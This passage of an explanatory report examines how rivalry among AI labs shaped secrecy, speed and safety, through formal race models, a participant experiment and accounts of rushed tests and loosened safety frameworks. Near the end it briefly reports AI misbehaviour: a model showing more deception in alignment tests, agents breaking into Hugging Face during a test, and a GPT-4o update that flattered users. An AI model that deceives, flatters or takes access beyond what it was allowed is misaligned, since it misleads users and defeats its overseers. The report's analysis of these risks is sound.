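Others did the same. Epoch AI's database lists the training compute of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as unknown, but it has confident estimates for several Chinese models that anyone can download, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2. A company that is behind has fewer advantages to protect, and it can win users and recruits by releasing its work openly, as Google hoped to do with TensorFlow.

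Google DeepMind kept publishing freely for longer than OpenAI. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the lab had tightened its publication rules (recounted in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Researchers needed several approvals to publish, and "strategic" papers on generative AI, which produces text and images, had to wait six months. At the recent rate of turnover, three or four models would hold first place on Epoch AI's index in that time.

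Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces one researcher's comment to a newspaper: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google's output at the NeurIPS conference has not fallen, so a count of papers would not reveal this reluctance to publish, which affects the few results that competitors would most like to read.

Competition also changed what DeepMind's scientists worked on. AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, won Hassabis and John Jumper a share of a Nobel Prize, and the lab released its predictions for free. By July 2026 Google had moved most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors to other work, according to a *Financial Times* analysis described in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

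Competition speeds up AI development, but secrecy partly offsets this effect. OpenAI built GPT on an idea from a Google paper, and a new lab today could not expect to find an equally important idea in one. The quick spread of reasoning models suggests that secrecy delays competitors by months rather than years, because researchers change employers and a working product shows other labs that it can be built.

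### How fast would Google have gone alone?

The effect of competition is easiest to estimate for the timing of chatbot releases. Google described its Meena chatbot in January 2020 but didn't open Bard to the public until March 2023, and did so only because of pressure from a rival. Without that pressure, it would probably have continued with small trials such as the LaMDA app, and the public might have waited several more years for a general chatbot.

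Epoch AI's scores offer some evidence about capabilities. PaLM 2, Google's best model in May 2023, scored 114.7, which was 11.5 points below GPT-4. Scores typically rose 6 points a year in that period, so Google was about two years behind, though the margin of error on PaLM 2's score is wide enough that the two models may have been tied. The first Google model to score above GPT-4 was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4. Google reached that level under great pressure, after merging its labs, and knowing that such a model was possible. It would presumably have taken longer otherwise.

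There are also reasons to expect a shorter delay. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, Google might have kept Sutskever, Amodei and others who left for those labs. It would still have faced competition from Microsoft, Meta and Baidu. Chips would also have kept getting cheaper, making any given model easier to build each year.

It seems reasonable to guess that without rivalry between labs, AI would have reached GPT-4's level one to three years later, though nobody can test this. An estimate based on spending gives a delay of a similar order of magnitude. If rivalry had caused all the growth in spending and none of the improvement in methods, removing it would have cut the pace of progress by a little under half. That figure may be too high, since useful products attract money even without rivals, or too low, since researchers find better methods partly by running expensive experiments.

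Slower release would not have slowed development by the same amount. Raghavan's testimony describes Google improving its technology in private while the public saw very little of it. Without rivals, Google could have continued to do this with much stronger systems.

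## What models of AI races predict about speed and safety

Researchers can't observe how the 2010s would have gone without OpenAI, so they study competition with mathematical models, in which they can change the number of labs and keep everything else the same. In most of these models, more competitors make development faster and a catastrophe more likely. The size of the effect depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can check, and under some assumptions an extra competitor makes the race safer. One experiment provides some evidence that people copy a competitor's unsafe choices, but it did not test whether having a competitor made them less careful.

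### A small lead leaves little room for safety

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared in a journal in 2016. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and four quantities describe the race:

- **Capability**, *c*, is how fast a team could go if it took no precautions.
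- **Safety effort**, *s*, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). It is also the probability that the team's AI works without causing a disaster.
- **The score**, *c* − *s*, decides the race. Precautions slow a team down, so they count against it, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- **Enmity**, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

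A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. OpenAI's founders would have had a high *e* towards DeepMind.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety effort *s*, the runner-up can let it win, which is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. Or the runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety effort to just below *s* − Δ, which makes up for its lower capability. Its AI then succeeds with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is what winning is worth. Overtaking does not pay as long as

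(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

With a gap of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety effort is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* falls to 0.5 and the gap stays the same, safety effort doubles to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. Complete safety requires a gap of at least *e*.

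The most capable team wins in every one of these cases. The danger comes from the runner-up's threat to overtake, which forces the leader to give up precautions it would otherwise take. Scott Alexander made a similar, informal argument about OpenAI, writing that a careful developer needs a head start. If the short leads on Epoch AI's index since 2024 reflect small gaps in capability, the model implies that Google could have taken more precautions in 2015 without being overtaken than the leading lab can now.

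Lowering enmity would improve safety even if the gap stayed the same. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack applied the model to firms that promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the firms value the chosen causes as highly as their own profits, a promise to give away half of the prize halves the effective enmity. In the example with a gap of 0.2 and *e* = 1, that would raise the winner's safety effort from 0.2 to 0.4. Google owns nearly 14% of Anthropic and would share in its success, which should also lower enmity, though by less.

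### Why knowing more can raise the danger

Armstrong and his colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

A team that knows nobody's capability, not even its own, has the same 1/*n* chance of winning as each of the other *n* − 1 teams. If it cuts its safety effort by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now riskier, which costs ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

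*s* = μ/(*en*),

again with a maximum of 1. Here are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

An uninformed team cannot tell whether a cut in safety would win it the race, so most of the time it would take the extra risk for nothing. A runner-up that knows the leader's exact position also knows how large a cut it needs to win, and the leader has to respond to that threat.

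Ignorance is always safest in this model, but when teams hardly mind losing and skill counts for little, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only their own. For two teams with *e* = 0.2 and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 35% if they know everyone's capability and 72% if they know only their own.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the truth that a team would not know its own capability, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Outsiders now compare the labs' released models on the same benchmarks, so labs know much more about one another than they did then.

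Adding teams raises the danger in every row of the table, but it can lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with more teams, the best one is less likely to be weak. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

Nobody knows how to measure μ or *e* for real labs, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also treats the race as a single decision, but real labs can change their precautions as they learn more. The model is more useful for identifying which changes raise or lower the risk than for estimating its size.

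### When hurrying is better for everyone

In some situations it makes sense for every developer to hurry. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) looked for these situations in *To regulate or not*, using a model in which developers copy others who are doing well rather than work out the best strategy. Some developers always work safely, some always work unsafely, and others start safely and then do whatever their opponent did in the previous round.

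Unsafe developers work *v* times as fast as safe ones and avoid the cost of precautions, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback and lose all their gains. In a short race for a very large prize, the outcome depends on two conditions.

Two safe developers split the prize. So do two unsafe ones, but they get it *v* times as quickly and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. The pair is therefore better off being safe if *v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

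*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

This does not mean that developers will choose safety. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe opponent and half of it from an unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half or nothing. If each meets both kinds equally often, the unsafe developer wins three times as much, before counting its speed and its setbacks. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only if 3*v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

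*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

Suppose cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. When the risk of a setback is below 33%, developers hurry and are better off for it. Above 78%, they are careful out of self-interest. Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better by being safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that rules requiring caution are needed only in this middle range. The range widens with more competitors, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who cuts corners and wins.

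In a very long race, everyday income matters more than the distant prize, and safe behaviour usually spreads without any rules. Developers may even be too cautious when the risk is low. A lab's beliefs about how soon AGI will arrive can therefore affect how it behaves, even if those beliefs are wrong. In 2017, for example, Ilya Sutskever gave Musk a forecast that described a short race.

Han and his colleagues measure the welfare of the developers. In the basic version, a setback hurts only the developer who took the risk. When they spread the damage among all the competitors instead, the thresholds for a short race did not change. But a catastrophe would also hurt people outside the race, who had no chance of the prize. For them, the expected harm from hurrying could exceed the benefit even when the risk is well below 33%.

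### Dividing the same resources among more firms

A new lab can add chips and researchers to an industry or take them from existing labs. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied the case where total resources stay fixed and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same resources among more firms leads to a larger fraction being spent on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

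The formula for uninformed teams, *s* = μ/(*en*), suggests one reason. A firm's precautions matter only if it wins, and one of ten equal firms has a one-in-ten chance of winning. Moving faster raises that chance.

Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also found that building AGI is worth the risk to firms only if the number of firms stays below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

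Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm would lose 200 in a catastrophe and gain 100 by winning safely. Its rivals will build AGI anyway, with a 50% chance of catastrophe. If the firm stays out, its expected result is −100. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, without changing the risk, it adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 and expects −75. The firm therefore does better by joining, although it would much prefer that nobody built AGI, which would leave it at zero. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, similarly concludes that a race to AGI stops only if the participants have to bear the losses from ruin themselves.

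This could explain why people such as Musk and Dario Amodei have warned about AI while spending billions on it. Their position is at least consistent, since a person can want everyone to stop and still think it pointless to stop alone. But someone who mainly wanted to win could behave the same way, so we cannot infer their motives from the model.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, they can make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. Above the critical number of firms, they make it more dangerous. A limit on chips could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry and increase it in a concentrated one, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

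### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to estimate how much faster labs go because they compete. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to use for making their models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and customers get the rest.

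Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about how to control each level of capability when it reaches it. A catastrophe caused by any lab ruins all of them. The table gives the main results.

| Situation | Computing used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
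| Three separate labs, no reward for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The "one rule" is the research share that would maximize the labs' total profit if all of them had to use it. The percentage is very low, but Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months a lab would have nearly 3,000 times its original computing power, so even 0.06% would be more than it started with.

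Gan explains the difference between 18 and 69 months by how much safer one more month of delay must make the world before a lab accepts it. Labs acting together lose from waiting only because their profits come later. Gan puts this loss at 0.25% a month, so they keep delaying until another month would reduce the total hazard by less than that.

A lab acting alone accounts for only a third of the danger, so if it slows down by a month, it removes a third as much hazard as all three labs would by slowing down together. It still bears the full loss from its own delay. Because the hazard is shared, the requirement rises from 0.25% to 0.75%.

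The labs also compete for a commercial prize, worth half of the industry's final value, which goes to one of them. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third. For *N* labs, with *r* for the monthly cost of waiting, κ for the strength of the contest and π for the prize's share of the total value, the requirement is

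*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25% a month.

That is 33 times what the labs would require if they acted together, so racing labs turn down many delays that would benefit them all.

In Gan's model, the contest between labs and the hazard they share reinforce each other. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12% without the contest, to 33% if the contest stays but each lab takes full account of the danger it creates, and to 6% with both changes. The contest therefore accounts for 91% of the drop from 75% to 6% if Gan removes it first, 39% if he removes it second, and 65% on average.

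### How much of Gan's result is assumed

The 18 months in Gan's comparison is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The three labs and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from the same example. Gan also assumed that racing labs would use half of their computing power for capability research, and he set the strength of the contest to make them do so. The model produced the 69-month figure, but that figure depends on all of these inputs.

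For the same reason, the model cannot independently show that the contest drives labs to race. Gan calculated how much of the assumed speed the other forces could explain and attributed the rest to the contest. But the calculation does show that, in his scenario, impatience and the shared hazard would not be enough to produce that speed.

The result is weaker when the danger is smaller. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the contest explains 44% of the gap on average. If the chance is below about 12%, the model can't produce the assumed research share however strong the contest is, because labs would go faster than that even without a prize for being early. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though the surveys didn't ask them to assume that AI would advance this quickly.

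Delay also helps only if people learn to make AI safer in the meantime. If safety knowledge did not grow, going slowly would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even labs acting together would not slow down. Gan assumes that half of the normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, which favours waiting. He also leaves out foreign competitors, the benefits of faster progress to customers, and the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone other than the labs.

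In the model, if every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, the racing labs give up some of the added protection to go faster. They move from 50% to 75% capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, whereas under a common rule it would be 4%. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in this model it would not slow the race.

One careful lab also reduces the risk less than might be expected. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35% and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from a rule that binds every lab. In other models, two firms can sometimes keep each other from racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds this for firms that are level with each other and not too far ahead of what is safe.

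### Publishing everything

In Gan's model, openness would, unexpectedly, slow labs to the same pace as a common rule would. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead, and the race would end. Each lab's research would also advance the whole industry, so each lab would have to consider all of the danger it added.

This need not contradict Armstrong and his colleagues, who found that information makes races more dangerous. The teams in their model learn only how capable their rivals are, and use that to decide how much safety to give up. In Gan's case, teams can use their rivals' work, and there is no lead to fight over.

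Real publication would fall well short of this. Labs could keep some research private, and a lab that delayed publishing would have a head start until it published. Google DeepMind holds back some of its papers for six months, and in Gan's model a six-month lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 1.6. Gan's result also does not answer Alexander's 2015 objection that a reckless outsider could use whatever the careful labs published.

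### One lab or several?

The models mostly agree that a single developer would be safest. In the model of Armstrong and his colleagues, a team without rivals has no reason to give up any safety. With one lab, Gan's formula gives the same answer as the common rule, a risk of 6%. The risk rises to 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four, so each new competitor adds less risk than the one before. If this is right, founding a second serious lab mattered much more for safety than founding a sixth.

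OpenAI's founders would have objected that it matters who the single developer is, which the models can partly take into account. Suppose someone values a safe success by OpenAI at 1 and a safe success by Google at 1 − *e*. Using Gan's risks, Google alone is worth 0.94 × (1 − *e*). Two labs with equal chances are worth 0.47 × (1 − *e*/2), because a catastrophe is much more likely but OpenAI wins half the time. These values are equal when *e* is about 0.67. Founding a rival would therefore have been worth the added risk only to someone who thought a future run by Google was less than a third as good as one run by OpenAI.

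Musk may well have thought so in 2016, given his fear of Hassabis. To agree, most people would probably need stronger evidence against Google than the founders had. But the calculation assumes very high risks, and OpenAI's founding did not turn a monopoly into a race, because Google was never the only developer. If the founding affected risk less than the calculation assumes, a milder preference for OpenAI would have been enough.

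The models also assume that a single developer would understand the danger and act sensibly to protect its own future. A real monopolist might underestimate the risk, and it would have no rivals' mistakes to learn from or safer methods to copy. Amodei's "race to the top" depends on such copying, which the models leave out.

### An experiment with 338 people

Testing whether people behave as the models predict requires observing their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to act as companies in a technology race and analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs. Han also worked on the 2019 model of imitation.

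In each round, both players chose to develop their technology safely, which moved them one step forward, or unsafely, which moved them one and a half. They also earned points:

| Your choice | Opponent safe | Opponent unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

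In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, players are tempted to be unsafe. If both are always safe, each gets 59 points. With a maximum risk of 60%, a player who makes a single unsafe choice against an opponent who makes none wins the race, has a 7% chance of a setback and expects 103 points. The opponent gets less than 9. If both are always unsafe, each expects only 27.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and neither came true. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but in both groups about 56% of choices from the second round on were unsafe. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict how they would play, but it did not. In a group added later with a maximum risk of 10%, 64% of choices were unsafe, so people did respond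 somewhat to a very large difference in risk.

The clearest other pattern was that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player who had just been safe would be unsafe next, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The conditional strategy in the 2019 model similarly starts safely and then copies the opponent.

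This finding is suggestive, but less secure because the researchers had not predicted it. It was also weaker in their preregistered analysis, where it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057, against the usual threshold of 0.05). That analysis accounted for some pairs being more inclined to unsafe play throughout, so some of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both players would have taken risks anyway.

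The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option if both players had been safe in the previous round. This effect was barely significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). The two versions differed only in whether they accounted for each player's first choice. After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or reversed. The experiment is therefore better evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads between competitors than that falling behind causes it.

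The players were strangers competing for a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk. Every participant had an opponent, so Fernández Domingos and Han could compare people who faced different risks, but could not compare people in a race with people working alone. A version in which some participants had no competitor would test much more directly whether a second lab makes the first one less careful.

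## What competition has done to safety testing and safety commitments

AI labs have loosened some of their written safety promises because of competition, and they have said so. People who worked on OpenAI's models also blame competition for hurried safety tests in 2024 and 2025. For other changes, such as publishing documentation late, the evidence is mostly that they happened while rivals were close. Timing alone proves little, because labs also change their practices in response to new laws, better testing methods or a different view of which dangers matter.

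### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. It spent far less time on GPT-4o, a faster model that could also hold spoken conversations. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that safety staff had fitted the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the May launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. A member of the testing team said that a week was enough to finish the tests but was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

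Sources told *The Wall Street Journal* that September that executives had wanted to show GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference to draw attention away from it. OpenAI presented the model on 13 May 2024, the day before the conference opened. According to the sources, staff had nine days to test the model, worked 20-hour days and could not double-check their results. Those results suggested that the model was safe enough, but the sources said a later analysis found that it exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs.

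The sources were anonymous, but they named the rival and the event OpenAI wanted to beat. No other case links a specific test as closely to a competitor's plans.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the report, attributes this to eight people familiar with the work, who also described the tests as less thorough. Some testers had less than a week, which one called "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. A test lasting a few days could easily miss dangerous capabilities. Another tester, who had worked on GPT-4, told the *Financial Times* that some of that model's were discovered only two months into testing.

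METR, an outside evaluator, confirmed under its own name that month that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple methods. METR did not say why OpenAI was in a hurry, but the *Financial Times* attributed the haste to pressure to keep a competitive edge.

OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's new safety framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up. It said experts would still examine some capabilities in depth.

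That explanation is partly convincing. At the pace of OpenAI's later releases, six months of testing for each numbered model would have meant about three models in testing at any time. A small improvement to a model that people already use also needs less testing than a new kind of system. But an automated test can find only the dangers that somebody thought to look for. The automation explanation also depends partly on competition, because a lab with faster tests can either run more of them in the same time or run the same number and release sooner, and rivals make the second choice more attractive.

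David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches and helped draft its safety framework. After resigning, he wrote in *The Atlantic* in October 2026 that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He objected most to the company releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared. Zvi notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction, so his complaint does not depend on extreme forecasts.

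Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture. His account is strong evidence of haste, but investors' expectations or the staff's own ambition could cause it as easily as competition could. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

### Google's late model card

A model card, which some labs call a system card, describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card until 16 April. The first version was six pages long, and critics complained that it gave little information about tests for dangerous capabilities. Google and other companies had promised governments, at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, to be open about such tests.

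Google said it had not published a model card because the release was experimental, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini products, told the news site TechCrunch that the company had already tested the model for safety and was releasing models more often to keep up with a fast-moving industry. Google gave competition as its reason for the pace of its releases, but not for the missing card. It is plausible that competition contributed to both, because a company that releases models faster without also documenting them faster will fall behind on documentation.

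Because of the delay, outsiders could not read about the tests during the few weeks when Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on Epoch AI's index. Other labs did much the same that year. OpenAI published the card for its deep research agent about three weeks after launch, and released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its card in August.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

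Written commitments give clearer evidence than release dates, because labs usually have to explain a change in them. OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It attached four conditions. It would have to

- "rigorously confirm" that the danger had really changed,
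- tell the public that it was relaxing its requirements,
- judge that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and
- hold its own safeguards "at a level more protective", by which it meant more protective than the other developer's.

The argument for the clause is about marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what already exists. If a rival's unguarded model will help anyone make a pathogen, strict filters on OpenAI's model protect few people, because an attacker can use the rival's. The filters would also lose OpenAI customers. But this argument works only if the two models are close substitutes. If they make different mistakes, an attacker who fails with one may succeed with the other, so a second weakly guarded model adds real danger.

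The fourth condition also ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful developer in the field. One reckless lab could lower the minimum for every company with such a clause, though the third condition limits how far. OpenAI decides whether it has met these conditions, and outsiders can easily check only the public acknowledgement. Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

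The same update removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI's framework covers, which is striking after the reports about GPT-4o. OpenAI said that it now tracked only risks that met five criteria, including that the harm be severe and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, and that it would address persuasion through other policies. Nothing on record connects the decision to a rival.

### What Anthropic dropped in 2026

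Anthropic's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, contained a stronger promise than OpenAI's. It set levels of safeguards to match the dangers a model might pose. Anthropic said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards, as quoted by PC Gamer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that the promise covered both developing and deploying models.

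On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its unilateral commitment to pause AI development if safety required it. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributed the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

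In this case, a document and a witness both cite competition as a cause. However, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so the company had changed its promise because of competition before the promise ever required it to stop.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in the accompanying announcement. It had found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Governments had become less interested in safety rules. Some of the protections Anthropic had in mind for later models were also more than any company could provide alone. For example, the research organisation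 RAND had described the highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible".

These difficulties made the promise hard to keep, but a company without rivals could still have kept it by stopping until the tests or the security improved. Anthropic found stopping unacceptable because it expected others to continue.

Anthropic's old promise had also been less absolute than the headlines about its removal implied. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. OpenAI used the same reasoning for its clause six months later.

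The new policy includes an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. The promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in February roughly as models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
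| It has strong evidence that all relevant competitors "are able to make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained" | To match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay applies when a competitor is close behind and at least one competitor is careless. That is the most likely case, since leads on Epoch AI's index have been short. The formal models of AI races likewise predict that a developer with a short lead will give up precautions.

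Anthropic partly filled this gap in April 2026 by adding that it might pause in other circumstances too. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix does not cover. This is a statement of intent, and Anthropic would still decide at the time whether to pause.

### Similar wording at Google DeepMind

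Google DeepMind (2025) used almost the same language when it updated its framework in February 2025, a year before Anthropic's revision. It called protecting advanced models from theft a "collective-action problem" and wrote that the value of one company's precautions would be "significantly reduced if not broadly applied across the field". In the framework itself, it added that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

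Google set out no conditions as specific as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, so readers cannot tell what a rival would have to do before Google relaxed a safeguard. Google's framework has not become weaker overall as a result. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the April 2026 version, judged that version an improvement, partly because of a stricter security standard, but found that it still relied on Google's own judgement with little external accountability.

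### Safeguards that spread, and safeguards that cost money

Good practices have also spread between labs, as Dario Amodei hoped they would in a "race to the top." Safety frameworks are the main example. Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt theirs, but the nonprofit METR introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

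GovAI notes that voluntary safety frameworks then became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This makes it hard to tell whether competition or regulation led labs to publish them. A lab that published a framework in 2023 may have been trying to match a rival or get ahead of a law, but some developers are now legally required to publish one whatever their rivals do.

The labs have also delayed releases to their own disadvantage. Amodei listed several such delays in autumn 2026, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but gave them only to selected partners for defensive work until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in hacking and made them generally available. Amodei thought this had probably used up "a significant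 chunk of a several-month model lead". He was defending his company, and Zvi believes that other considerations compelled it to act in several of the cases on the list. Still, the episode fits the appendix to Anthropic's policy fairly well, because the company delayed when it believed it was ahead.

OpenAI held back a model even though it had no such lead. On 28 September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly on alignment tests and shown more deception, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI had said in August it would slow development while it overhauled its research systems, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that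 OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models. Caution after a public failure also protects a company's reputation and its standing with regulators, so these decisions may owe more to the incident than to OpenAI's ordinary procedures. Still, they are clear counterexamples to the claim that a lab in a race will release whatever it has.

### Do customers reward safety?

Customers have reason to pay for a model that does not leak or delete their files, but they are worse at judging faults that they cannot see or that they enjoy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter people, and withdrew the update within days after complaints. The company later wrote that some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because users in a trial seemed to like the new version.

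The best evidence suggests that customers may avoid AI companies that take precautions against catastrophic risks. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block a good deal of legitimate research. Amodei wrote that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and that competitors sometimes win business by advertising more permissive models. Anthropic kept the filters, but they protect its competitors' customers as much as its own, so few buyers have a reason to put up with the inconvenience.

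### Outside evaluators

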